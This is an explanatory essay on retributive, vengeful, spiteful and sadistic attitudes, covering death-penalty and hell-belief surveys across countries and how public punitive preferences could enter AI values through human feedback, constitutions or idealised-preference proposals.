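# Retributive, punitive and sadistic attitudes in the population and their bearing on AI values

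## What punitive attitudes are and where they enter an AI's values

Punitive attitudes are people's views about how harshly to treat those who have done wrong. Criminologists study them because they influence sentencing policy, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer at all. These attitudes now also matter for AI, because developers train AI systems partly on human judgements, and some proposals would have more powerful systems act on the combined preferences of a whole population. Part of that population wants other people to suffer. Some would limit the suffering to the guilty and end it at some point, while others would let it continue forever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in which between 11 and 25 percent of respondents, depending on the country, consistently favoured creating a hell for evil people if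 none exists.

If an AI is to act on what people want, should it count their desire for others to suffer? For now, courts and prisons limit how far anyone can act on that desire. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus worries that future technology could satisfy a wish for the suffering of an outgroup (people seen as belonging to a different group) on an enormous scale. The desire for others to suffer takes several quite different forms, and a policy that suits one may be badly wrong for another.

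### One murderer, five attitudes

Take a man rightly convicted of murder. An illness has since left him too weak to hurt anyone, and he has enough money to live without crime. The judge can sentence him to prison in public and then, in secret, send him to a comfortable tropical island, where he now and then puts on prison clothes for a camera. The public sees the footage and believes that he is serving his time. Nobody will ever find out. Should the judge do it? (The case adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), where the offender is a rapist.)

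The details of the case remove the usual practical reasons for punishing, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* lists. General deterrence means discouraging the public from crime by threatening punishment, and the fake footage maintains that threat. Specific deterrence means discouraging this offender from reoffending, incapacitation means making him unable to, and reform means changing his motives so that he chooses not to. His illness already makes him unable to reoffend, so none of these three would prevent anything. The footage also gives the deceived public a less obvious benefit described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), the satisfaction of people who want to see wrongdoers suffer, which may keep them from private revenge.

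A *punitive* attitude is support for harsh punishment, whatever the reason for it. Someone who wants long sentences only because she thinks they prevent murders is punitive, and she should choose the island. Evidence could also undermine her support for harshness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence suggests that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the sentence, and that locking up drug dealers does little to reduce drug crime because others take their places. If she agrees with Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, that punishment is itself an evil, she must also oppose any severity beyond what prevention requires.

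A *retributive* attitude is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not their suffering prevents anything. Someone who holds it will refuse the island, and many people share the intuition that it would be unjust. The legal philosopher Michael Moore builds a theory on that intuition. He argues that it is good in itself that the guilty get what they deserve, and that their desert is reason enough to punish them, though other goods can outweigh that reason, for instance when the wrong is minor.

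But some people who talk about desert would not refuse. Philosophers distinguish positive retributivism, on which desert is a reason to punish, from negative retributivism, on which desert only rules out punishing the innocent or punishing anyone more than they deserve. A negative retributivist needs some further purpose to punish, and the island case removes the practical ones.

Positive retributivists also disagree about what is wrong with the island. According to the fair-play theory, the murderer gained an advantage by abandoning the self-restraint that everyone else exercises, and the island lets him keep that advantage. Jean Hampton thought that punishment must defeat the murderer's implied claim to be worth more than the victim. Antony Duff sees punishment as a message meant to bring the offender to repent, and the murderer on the island doesn't receive it. Several philosophers think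 wrongdoers deserve a burden imposed in response to the wrong, or the feeling of guilt, rather than suffering as such. Philosophical retributivism is therefore broader than the attitude defined here, and a questionnaire item about whether criminals "deserve to suffer" will miss some retributivists.

Retributivism faces serious objections. Some critics argue that nobody has the kind of free will that desert requires. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, thought it mysterious how two evils, wickedness and suffering, could add up to a good, and T. M. Scanlon calls the idea that suffering could be good in itself morally repugnant. Others trace retributive intuitions to emotions that evolved to stabilise cooperation, and see no reason why such emotions should track moral truth. Retributivists have replies to these objections. The ability to weigh reasons and choose may be all the freedom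 that desert requires. Those who ground punishment in a duty to respond to wrongdoing need not call suffering good. And the evolutionary argument, if it works, also undermines the intuitions about value on which rival theories rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks retributivism among the dominant candidates for a positive justification of punishment, so a designer of AI systems can't simply dismiss the refusal of the island as human error.

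A *vengeful* attitude is the wish to get back at a wrongdoer by making him suffer. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished revenge from retribution in several ways. On his account, revenge is personal and involves "pleasure in the suffering of another", while retribution needs no emotion, or involves only pleasure that justice is done. Gerber and Jackson (2013), in *Retribution as revenge and retribution as just deserts*, tested whether ordinary people's answers reflect a similar distinction. They asked 176 people online about two aims of punishment: getting even with offenders by making them suffer, and having offenders compensate society in proportion to the harm. The answers fell along two separate dimensions. People who scored high on revenge tended to want their own group to dominate others, to support harsh punishment, and to be willing to deny accused people fair procedures. Once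 the researchers controlled for revenge, people who scored high on just deserts tended to *support* fair procedures.

Gerber and Jackson conclude that beliefs about proportion and compensation limit the effects of revenge. They may be right, but a single survey of 176 people can't establish that causal claim. People who care about fairness may simply favor both proportion and fair trials. Their revenge scale also omits the personal tie that Nozick considers part of revenge, since it concerns the state's treatment of strangers. In this broader sense, a vengeful judge could turn down the island without having any connection to the victim.

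A person acting from *spite* wants somebody else to be worse off, whether or not that person has committed a crime, and may accept a loss to bring it about. A spiteful judge refuses to send the murderer to the island because the murderer would have a more pleasant life there than the judge has at home. *Sadism* is a tendency to enjoy the suffering of others. A sadistic judge refuses because there would be no suffering to enjoy. Psychologists speak of everyday sadism because they find the tendency in varying degrees across the general population. Antisocial preferences, which are preferences that others be worse off, usually come from spite, sadism, envy or malice.

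Four of the five attitudes can produce the same refusal, so we can't distinguish those four using the island case alone. Two changes to the case make them easier to distinguish.

| Attitude | Choose the island? | If the man proves innocent | Once he has served what the crime merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive, purely to prevent crime | Yes | Free him, unless holding him prevents enough crime | Free him, unless holding him prevents enough crime |
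| Retributive, with a proportional limit | No | Free him | Free him |
| Vengeful | No | Free him and go after the real killer | Perhaps keep going |
| Spiteful | No | Keep him | Keep him |
| Sadistic | No | Keep him | Keep him |

The first row contains an old embarrassment for purely preventive theories: in principle they allow the punishment of someone known to be innocent, if it would reduce crime by enough. Retributivists regard their own firm "free him" as one of the best things about their view. (Real people mix these attitudes, of course. A juror can believe sincerely in desert and also enjoy the sentencing.)

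The deceived public in the island case is content, but the retributive part of it wanted actual punishment and was shown only a film of it. An AI built to make people feel satisfied would therefore choose the island, while an AI built to carry out their preferences would have a reason to refuse. Whether a punitive preference counts depends partly on which aim the designer has in mind.

### Why a retributivist can oppose unlimited punishment

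Retributivism in its standard form limits punishment by requiring it to be proportionate to the gravity of the wrong, which depends on how much harm the wrongdoer did or risked and how culpable he was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* distinguishes ordinal from cardinal proportionality. Ordinal proportionality requires only that worse crimes get heavier punishments. People across a wide range of demographic groups agree closely on how to rank even subtly different thefts and assaults. But a scale from a $1 fine to a $100 fine can preserve that ranking, and so can one from 40 to 60 years in prison, so murder could be punished with a $100 fine or littering with 40 years in prison. Cardinal proportionality rules out such results by tying crimes to absolute amounts of punishment. Since nobody can derive these amounts exactly,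 one workable method is to fix a few anchor points within a plausible range and use the ranking to fill in the rest.

Now suppose that the murder merits thirty years. After thirty years, any further punishment is suffering the man does not deserve, and a retributivist has the same objection to it as to locking up an innocent man. The same argument applies if he deserves three hundred years or three million, because endless punishment exceeds any finite sentence. A proportional retributivist who wants to defend endless punishment has to say that some wrongs are infinitely grave, which is a large extra claim.

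Historical evidence supports this only in part. "An eye for an eye" began as a rule that retaliation must not exceed the original harm. But Judeo-Christian thinking about retribution gives a large role to a God who knows everything and repays good and wicked people exactly as they deserve. People who believe in an eternal hell presumably think it is just.

Some writers also doubt that retribution itself includes a limit on punishment. *The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* treats proportionality as a restriction that people place on the retributive impulse for other reasons, such as wanting the law to stand against cruelty. The philosopher Michael McKenna defends a form of retributivism without any proportionality requirement. If they are right, a person can hold a retributive attitude without any such limit, so researchers who find strong belief in desert still have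 to ask separately how much suffering respondents would accept.

### Three ways into an AI

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes alignment as the science of getting AI models to follow the requests, preferences and values of humans or of humanity. Someone must first decide which values the system should act on and put them in a form that can train or govern it. This step, called value specification, raises a question Caputo takes from legal theory about whose values to use. Public attitudes to punishment can enter an AI's values at three places.

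One way punitive attitudes can enter an AI's values is through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A language model first learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text. Developers then have it write several answers to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict how raters would score a new answer. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Suppose a user asks whether a dying murderer should go free, and one draft answer recommends mercy while the other recommends that he die in prison. If most raters prefer the harsher draft, the model shifts a little in that direction, perhaps on other questions too.

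The raters may have different reasons for the same choice. One thinks that mercy would encourage other killers, another thinks that the man deserves to die in prison, and a third enjoys the thought of him dying there. In a plain comparison all three choose the same response, so the reward model gets no direct information about which attitude led to the choice. The developer also hires and instructs the raters, and their views on punishment may not match those of the public in any country.

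Punitive attitudes can also enter an AI's values through a *constitution*, a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model and judge its behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one called *Claude's Constitution*, which describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for the model. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses it to generate synthetic training data and rank the model's responses. The public's attitudes influence such a document only as far as its writers allow. Anthropic sought feedback from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology and from earlier Claude models, according to The Decoder. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that the text gives the final say to the company's own decision-making processes. If a developer instead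 asked members of the public to propose principles or vote on them, a punitive majority could write its view directly into the constitution.

Even without a vote, general attitudes can come in through a constitution's wording. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a passage expressing the hope that people across ethical traditions would recognise the model's conduct as sensible, and plenty of those traditions are retributive. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) also lists seven hard constraints, on such things as weapons of mass casualty and illegitimate seizures of power, that no instruction from a user or a business can override. None is about punishment or cruelty as such, so a question like the island is left mostly to the model's broader judgement. Still, a constitution can include reasons, unlike a rater's click, so it could in principle direct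 a model to give weight to desert and none to spite.

The third place is the most speculative. Under some proposals, a very capable AI would serve humanity's *idealised preferences*, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition. Designers could add preference laundering, which means removing or correcting some preferences (sadistic ones, say) before combining the rest. Idealisation would probably treat the five attitudes differently. The voter who wants long sentences because she expects them to prevent murders could change her mind if she knew more about crime. The retributivist who refuses the island already accepts that punishing the man will do no practical good, so facts about crime rates give him no reason to reconsider, and only an argument about desert itself could change his mind.

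## Surveys on the death penalty and criminal sentences

Most evidence about how common punitive attitudes are comes from opinion polls, many of which ask about the death penalty. Pollsters have asked about it in dozens of countries, which allows international comparisons that are possible for few other questions. The answers vary greatly between countries and also depend on the wording of the question.

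### The death penalty in 81 nations

*Attitudes towards the death penalty* (McCarthy and Brunton-Smith, 2022) is the widest comparison. It examines whether people approve of the death penalty more in countries that still have it, and how far personal beliefs and national conditions explain who approves. It combines the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which reached about 135,000 adults in 81 nations between 2017 and 2020, mostly through face-to-face interviews. Respondents rated the death penalty from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

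About half chose 1, and another cluster chose the midpoint. McCarthy and Brunton-Smith counted everyone above 5 as a supporter. By that measure, overall support is 28 percent, with 37 percent in countries that keep the death penalty and 25 percent in countries that have abolished it. But someone who would execute only the organisers of a genocide might reasonably answer 3, and counting everyone who answered 2 or more raises the overall figure to 58 percent.

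Support for the death penalty reached 70 percent in Iran, with similar levels in Egypt and Taiwan, and fell below 10 percent in Georgia, Armenia, Greece and Iceland. Opinion doesn't always match the law. The United Kingdom abolished the death penalty long ago, yet 40 percent of its respondents supported it, compared with about 15 percent in Nigeria and Bangladesh, which retain it. Even so, differences between countries account for only about 14 percent of the total variation in support, and most of the variation is among people who live in the same country.

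McCarthy and Brunton-Smith estimated odds ratios to find out who supports the death penalty. The odds of support are the chance that a person supports the penalty divided by the chance that they don't. An odds ratio above 1 means that people with a characteristic have higher odds of support than otherwise similar people without it. If 25 percent of people without the characteristic support the penalty, an odds ratio of 1.32 means that about 31 percent of otherwise similar people with it do, and a ratio of 0.54 means that about 15 percent do.

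| Characteristic | Odds ratio where the death penalty is abolished | Odds ratio where it is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Man, compared with woman | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| Thinks immigrants are bad for the country's development | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| Wants a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections | 1.29 | 0.96 (no clear effect) |
| Worships frequently, compared with never | 0.54 | 1.13 |

Frequent worshippers are less supportive of the death penalty than non-worshippers in abolitionist countries and slightly more supportive elsewhere. The same pattern holds, more weakly, for people who are satisfied with their government's performance. Perhaps people who are comfortable with their society's institutions tend to accept whatever penalties those institutions already use. People who see politics as corrupt are more supportive, but only in abolitionist countries.

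Among countries that have abolished the death penalty, public support for it was higher in those with more homicides and in hard-line autocracies. Support had no clear link to inequality or to a country's general level of peace. Among countries that retain the penalty, no national condition predicted support, not even the number of death sentences, but this analysis covered only 17 countries and could easily have missed a real effect. Because the surveys questioned each person only once, they can't settle whether high homicide rates make people more punitive.

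### Recent polls in the United States and Japan

Gallup, an American polling company, asks whether people favour the death penalty "for a person convicted of murder" (*Death Penalty*, 2006). *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that 49 percent of US adults did in October 2026, the first reading under 50 percent since 1971. *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) reports that support rose from a record low of 42 percent in 1966 to 80 percent in 1994 and has since fallen by 31 points. Support remains far higher among Republicans (73 percent) than Democrats (28 percent).

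The drop from the previous year was only three points, which chance could easily produce in a sample of 1,200. The interviews also began the day after Tennessee failed to execute Christa Pike, who survived two doses of the lethal drug. But support was already weak before that. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) describes a Gallup poll published in June, in which a record-low 52 percent called the penalty morally acceptable, down from 71 percent in 2006.

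*Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that 66 percent of 3,554 adults favoured the death penalty in a Pew Research Center survey that July, 17 points above Gallup's October figure. Much of the gap probably arises because Gallup interviews by telephone, while Pew now works mainly online. When Pew ran both kinds of survey at nearly the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online, perhaps because some people don't like to tell a stranger on the phone that they favour executions. Since 2021, Pew's online figure has risen by six points, while Gallup's has fallen by five from the 54 percent reported in the Death Penalty Information Center's *2021 Gallup Poll Public Support for Capital Punishment Remains at Half-Century Low*. Gallup's long decline since 1994 is far too large to be noise, but it is hard to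 say which way American opinion has moved in the last five years.

People also answer differently when a survey offers an alternative to the death penalty. Gallup sometimes asks whether the death penalty or life imprisonment without parole is the better penalty for murder. In October 2019, 60 percent preferred the life sentence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion*, although 56 percent said that month that they favoured the death penalty. These figures add up to 116 percent, so at least 16 percent of Americans must have favoured the death penalty while thinking that life in prison was better. They apparently used "favour" to mean that they would accept executions.

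Japan's government polls its citizens on the death penalty every five years. In the latest survey, conducted by post in autumn 2024, 83.1 percent called the death penalty unavoidable and 16.5 percent wanted to abolish it. *Survey Finds Strong Public Support for Capital Punishment in Japan* reports a common criticism that the survey has no option saying simply that the penalty should continue, and that even a reluctant person can easily accept the word "unavoidable". When the same survey asked what should happen if Japan introduced life sentences without parole, the share in favour of abolition more than doubled to 37.5 percent, but 61.8 percent would still keep the death penalty, so the wording can't explain most of the support.

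### Courts in general and one offender in particular

For four decades, surveys around the world about ordinary sentences have found that between 70 and 80 percent of respondents think courts are too lenient, according to *Public judgement on sentencing*, a report from the Australian Institute of Criminology. Taken at face value, this means that a large majority wants offenders punished more harshly than they are now.

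Between 2007 and 2009, researchers in Tasmania surveyed 698 jurors from 138 criminal trials, who had heard the evidence and seen the offender in person. When asked what sentence they would impose, 52 percent proposed a more lenient one than the judge did, according to the University of Tasmania's *The Jury Projects*. After reading the judge's reasons, 90 percent called the actual sentence appropriate, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Sentencing research shows judges not out of touch with community views* (2011).

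Jurors who had just read a judge's careful explanation may have deferred to it, which would inflate the 90 percent figure. The 52 percent figure is more informative because the jurors had to name a sentence themselves. However, only about five jurors per trial took part, and those who volunteered may have been more lenient than those who didn't.

Many of these jurors still said that courts in general were too soft. Their general opinions moderated somewhat after they received more information, but a clear gap remained between their views of their own judge's sentence and of sentencing for sex, violent and property offences overall. Among jurors who had tried the type of offence in question, the gap almost disappeared for property crime, shrank for violent crime and persisted for sex crime. A person can evidently believe that courts are too lenient with rapists and also think that the rapist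 whose trial he sat through got about the right sentence.

*Measuring jurors' views on sentencing*, a later study in the Australian state of Victoria, surveyed 987 jurors from 124 trials. It concludes that jurors and judges agree much more closely than mass opinion polls suggest. There are notable exceptions. *Court result anger constant but deserved*, in the Bega District News, describes early results from an Australian jury study in which jurors were on average 12 months more lenient than the judge, but 63 percent wanted a more severe sentence when the offender had sexually abused a child under 12.

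People who have never sat on a jury show a similar gap. In 2009 a project group including Flemming Balvig and Janne Kivivuori studied all five Nordic countries, using telephone interviews, postal questionnaires with vignettes (short descriptions of specific cases) and focus groups that watched a filmed mock trial. On the telephone, people wanted stiffer sentences. But *The public sense of justice in Scandinavia* reports that when given vignettes, they chose less prison on average than courts impose, and in each of six cases a majority chose a punishment milder than actual practice. *Attitudes towards Punishment in the Nordic Countries* suggests that this is because people underestimate how severe sentences already are. A Dane who thinks a robber gets six months, when he actually gets eighteen, can sincerely want the sentence doubled and still favor a shorter one than the court imposes.

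Critics of the Nordic study pointed out that its list of possible punishments included some that the law doesn't allow for those crimes. A follow-up test on students suggested that these extra options drew people away from prison, so the study may well have exaggerated the public's mildness. *The public sense of justice in Scandinavia*, a reply to such criticism with the same title, emphasises the focus groups, in which participants discussed cases for an hour or two and then chose prison terms at or below those chosen by panels of judges. But if the participants and judges worked from the same flawed list, comparing their choices doesn't answer the complaint about actual sentences.

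The Australian jury studies and a British exercise don't have that problem, though the British exercise has other weaknesses. The UK government ran a website on which visitors sentenced an offender and then learned what the judge had decided. By the end of 2012, 39 percent of completed attempts matched the judge's sentence, 45 percent were less severe and 16 percent were more severe, according to the government's *Analysis of complete You be the Judge website experiences*. Visitors chose to take part and could make several attempts, so the results don't represent the British public, but they are consistent with the other findings.

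This gap could matter for an AI trained on public opinion. Voting on the principles in a constitution is like answering the general question about courts, whereas an RLHF rater compares answers to a particular request, which is closer to judging a vignette. The same people might therefore write a harsher rule than they would apply. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies involved an AI system.

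### Authoritarianism, social dominance and choice of sentence

Psychologists have long tried to explain punitive attitudes by personality, mostly using two questionnaires. One measures *right-wing authoritarianism*, a concept that goes back to work by Theodor Adorno and colleagues in 1950 on the psychological roots of fascism. According to *Authoritarianism Short Scale (KSA-3)*, Bob Altemeyer later reduced it to three components: aggression towards people who break the rules, submission to authority, and attachment to traditional norms (conventionalism). The other questionnaire measures *social dominance orientation*, a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others.

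In earlier studies, people who scored high on authoritarianism or group dominance tended to support harsher punishment. Gerber and Jackson found a link between revenge and group dominance, which fits this pattern. The usual theory is that authoritarians punish to protect social order, while dominance-oriented people punish to keep lower-ranking groups subordinate.

Criminologists distrust the measure of punitiveness behind many of these findings. A typical item asks whether respondents agree with a statement such as "offenders should be punished more severely". The item specifies neither the offenders nor the baseline for comparison, and the Nordic results show that respondents often have the wrong baseline in mind. In *Study challenges assumptions about authoritarianism and punitiveness in criminal sentencing*, Dolan (2025) explains that linking the two traits also risks circularity, because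 the authoritarianism scale itself contains statements about cracking down on rule-breakers. If a person agrees with one such statement in each questionnaire, the researcher may record a link between personality and punitiveness after measuring the same opinion twice.

*The authoritarian personality model of punitiveness is inconsistent in predicting punishment preferences* (Uhl, Marks and Ostaszewski, 2025) used vignettes instead of the general items. It drew on a 2022 survey of more than 11,000 people in Austria, Czechia, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Respondents read about five offences (assault on a stranger, beating a partner, rape of a stranger, rape of a partner, and evading child support) and chose a punishment for each, from none to a long prison term.

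The answers didn't fit well with the idea that punitiveness is a single trait, which would make people who are harsh on one crime similarly harsh on others. Statistically grouping people by their pattern of answers did yield clusters of low, medium and high punitiveness, but different crimes produced different patterns, and no single factor accounted for them.

The personality scales did worse than the theory predicts. People high in authoritarianism were more likely to be in either the most lenient or the harshest cluster, and less likely to be in the middle. Within the authoritarianism scale, aggression was associated with longer sentences and submission with shorter ones, while conventionalism had only weak and inconsistent effects. A total score that adds the three together obscures these differences.

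People who scored higher on social dominance orientation tended to choose more lenient sentences, especially in the rape cases. One guess is that people who are comfortable with hierarchy take violence against women less seriously, in which case their leniency has little to do with mercy. This leniency also made the link between authoritarianism and harsh sentences look weaker until the researchers took both scales into account. Overall, the two scales predicted sentences only modestly, and they didn't help distinguish the harshest respondents from the moderately harsh.

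The study covered only five crimes, two of them rapes. The vignettes also left out the offender's age and background, so respondents did not know which group the offender belonged to, and the study could not properly test a theory about keeping low-ranking groups in their place. It does undermine the assumption that a high authoritarianism score indicates a general desire for punishment.

National sentencing practice also seems to matter. *Punitiveness of society and criminal policy in six Central European countries* (Ostaszewski, Uhl and colleagues, 2024) used the same survey and found that the public's chosen sentences followed what domestic courts actually do more closely than they followed the maximum penalties in the criminal code. Germans, whose courts are comparatively mild, were far less punitive than the others. Either courts follow public opinion, or people learn from their courts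 what a normal sentence is. If the latter, the preferences recorded in surveys partly reflect familiarity with local custom.

### Support without a known motive

People can tell Gallup that they favour the death penalty because they expect executions to save lives, because they think some criminals deserve to die, or because they enjoy the suffering of others. So we can't tell from any of these figures how many people hold a retributive attitude.

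Follow-up questions give some indication of people's reasons. In the Pew survey of July 2026, 66 percent favoured the death penalty but only 39 percent said that it deters serious crime, so at least 27 percent of American adults favour it without believing that it deters. Many of these people are probably retributivists, but some may want to make sure that a murderer never kills again, or to give the victim's family some relief. Sixty-eight percent called the penalty morally justified, but that is weak evidence of retributivism, because a utilitarian who believed in deterrence would say the same.

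The Japanese survey let supporters give several reasons. Of those who called the death penalty unavoidable, 55.5 percent said that people who take a life should forfeit their own. That is about 46 percent of all respondents, the closest any of these polls comes to a count of retributivists. 53.4 percent of supporters also expected more atrocious crimes after abolition, according to The Statesman's *Over 80 per cent of Japanese people favour capital punishment*, so at least some gave both reasons. The most common reason, the feelings of victims and their families, could reflect compassion, a belief in desert or a wish for revenge on their behalf. *Moral Foundations, Intuitions of Justice, and the Intricacies of Punitive Sentiment* (2024) argues that concern about particular kinds of victims and offences may shape punitive attitudes as much as retribution does.

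Polls can also undercount retributivists, because some of them oppose the death penalty. Among Japanese respondents who wanted abolition, 71 percent cited the danger of wrongful sentences. Someone can give that answer and still firmly believe that the guilty deserve to suffer. A retributivist may also think that a murderer deserves life in prison. To separate the motives, researchers need experiments that vary the reasons for punishing one at a time.

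## Surveys on eternal punishment

Eternal punishment is suffering that a god or human beings impose on wrongdoers without end, whereas even the harshest prison sentence ends when the prisoner dies. Pollsters have collected plenty of data on how many people believe in it, but a person can believe that hell exists without thinking it just, and can think it just without wanting human beings to build one. For example, a missionary who believes in hell may spend her life trying to keep people out of it.

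### Believing in hell and thinking it just

Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) report in *Religious and spiritual beliefs* that 55 percent of US adults believe in a hell where people who lived badly and died unrepentant are punished forever. The figure comes from the latest Religious Landscape Study, for which Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 36,908 adults between July 2023 and March 2024. Belief in hell is most common among evangelical Protestants (82 percent), members of historically Black Protestant churches (81 percent) and Muslims (77 percent). A quarter of people with no religion believe in it.

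Some respondents probably reacted to the word "hell" more than to Pew's definition. About 43 percent of Buddhists and 42 percent of Hindus said they believed in this eternal hell. But the nearest equivalent in both traditions is Naraka, where people suffer only until they have exhausted their bad karma.

Belief in hell varies widely between countries. The Policy Institute at King's College London's *God, heaven and hell, and life after death* compares 24 countries in the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, and finds that 69 percent of Americans, 39 percent of Italians and 26 percent of Britons believe in hell. The American figure is 14 points above Pew's, perhaps because Pew's question describes what happens in hell, while the World Values Survey only names it. In Turkey the share was about 97 percent in 2012, according to data in IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021). WIN/Gallup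 International's *Global Report on Religion* (2017) puts it above 95 percent in Pakistan and below 20 percent in China.

These numbers are weak evidence of what people want. Most believers think that God made hell and alone decides who goes there, so their belief is about how the world is. Pew's definition of hell also exempts anyone who repents. Many believers don't expect everyone outside their own faith to go to hell. The Jerusalem Post describes a 2021 Pew survey in which 58 percent of American Christians said that more than one religion can lead to heaven.

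Many people who believe in hell also don't seem to think that ordinary sinners deserve it. In 2025, 57 percent of Americans told Lifeway, a Christian publisher with its own polling arm, that hell is a real place where certain people will be punished forever. But Lifeway Research's *Ligonier State of Theology 2025 White Paper* (2025) reports that only 23 percent agreed that "Even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation". So at least 34 percent of Americans believe in an eternal hell but don't accept that the smallest sin deserves it. Even among evangelical Protestants, 84 percent believe in hell, but only 38 percent agree that the smallest sin deserves damnation.

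Somebody who rejects the stricter claim may still think that Hitler belongs in hell, so the 23 percent figure is closer to a minimum for the share of Americans who think some eternal punishment is just. Neither poll included a question about whether people would want hell to exist if it didn't.

### The six-country survey

Althaus and his co-authors surveyed attitudes to eternal punishment for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They recruited 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Most American respondents were Christian, most British and Chinese respondents were atheist or agnostic, and most respondents in the other three countries were Muslim.

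Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale, on which 5 or more counted as agreement. The first was "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing ...". The second was "If I could create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever ...". The third was that "We should have a system in the world" that does this.

Two further questions tested whether respondents meant their earlier answers. The first was "For how long should the most evil or extremely immoral people ... be made to ..." It had eleven possible answers, from "Not at all" through minutes and hours to "Millions of years" and "Forever". The second was "Of all the people in the world, what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever?", which respondents answered on a slider from 0 to 100 percent.

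Respondents met the combined measure if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" and set the slider to 1 percent or higher. Althaus and his co-authors call such people "consistent and concerning" and report the rate for each statement separately.

| Statement | Agreed, US and UK | Agreed, other four countries | Met combined measure, US, UK and Pakistan | Met combined measure, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
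|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have the system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create the system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

All these figures come from the 1,084 people who remained after exclusions. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, didn't report answering with complete honesty, or didn't give a valid age between 18 and 110. Respondents had also said earlier what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives. Nobody can deserve both a happy life and unbearable pain forever, so the researchers excluded people whose two proportions added up to more than 110 percent. The extra 10 percentage points allowed for some arithmetic errors.

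The combined measure makes the most difference in Pakistan, where 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, 25 percent agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 percent met all three conditions. More than half of the people who wanted an eternal hell for all evil people said that less than 1 percent of humanity deserved it.

Althaus and his co-authors treat such drops mainly as inconsistency, which probably does explain much of them. But one percent of the world's population is more than 80 million people, so somebody who wants only mass murderers to be tortured forever could consistently leave the slider at zero. The combined measure is too strict in that respect, because it doesn't count such a person.

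More than half of the 1,084 respondents said that at least 1 percent of people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7 percent. Among respondents whose two proportions added up to no more than 100 percent, 45 percent put the share at 1 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 6 percent or more.

Rates on the combined measure don't track belief in hell. Americans are far more likely than Britons to believe in hell, yet the two countries have similar rates. About 19 percent of the Chinese sample met the measure for creating hell, roughly the share of people in China who believe in it. Pakistan has one of the highest levels of belief in the world but the lowest rate of the six countries on the measure. The comparison is loose, because the American online sample was much less religious than the country as a whole and the Pakistani data are poor, but it doesn't support using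 belief in hell as a substitute for measuring the desire for it.

### What the answers might mean

Someone who agrees that we should create hell may not hold a retributive attitude. He may think that fear of hell keeps people honest and prevents some murders. Although the statement describes hell as a punishment for evil people, he can still consider its effect on everyone else. Unlike the case of the murderer on the tropical island, none of the three statements rules out such reasons.

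The word "deserving" causes a different problem. A careful reader might think that anyone who deserves unbearable pain forever should, by definition, get it, and so agree with the second and third statements while believing that no such people exist. The slider question deals with this well, since a respondent who believes no one deserves such pain will set it to zero.

In mostly Muslim countries, respondents may also be reluctant to disagree with any statement in favour of hell, which is central to their scripture. If this were the main reason for the high rates there, the third statement, which does not mention hell, should have had a much lower rate than the first. In the group that includes Turkey and Saudi Arabia, the rates on the combined measure were similar, at 19 to 25 percent for the first statement and 19 to 24 percent for the third.

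A further objection is that people may not want to act on their survey answers. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but he is adamant that he would never want to act on it. A survey can record a similar fantasy as a policy preference. Althaus and his co-authors accept that answers to abstract hypotheticals are notoriously unreliable, but they add that sufficiently powerful AI could make acting on a preference as quick and abstract as answering a question about it. An AI system that asks people what they want and then does it would be acting on such answers. This argument seems right, though a designer could also make the system ask more than once.

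The researchers also tested whether agreement that we should create hell was correlated with other attitudes. They used Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely people's ranking on one question matches their ranking on another. Agreement correlated at 0.25 with scores on the ASP-8, a short questionnaire about enjoying other people's pain. They chose that scale because none of its items mentions people who deserve to suffer. Agreement also correlated with several items on ideological fanaticism, at between 0.26 and 0.37. The correlation was 0.37 for a statement that society should always uphold the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree, and 0.32 for a statement that some sources of knowledge provide absolute truth and that nobody should ever doubt them. For items on dehumanisation, it was 0.21.

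A correlation of 0.25 is modest. It means that differences in sadism account for roughly 6 percent (0.25 squared) of the variation in how people rank on the hell statement. Many people who want hell created must therefore have ordinary sadism scores.

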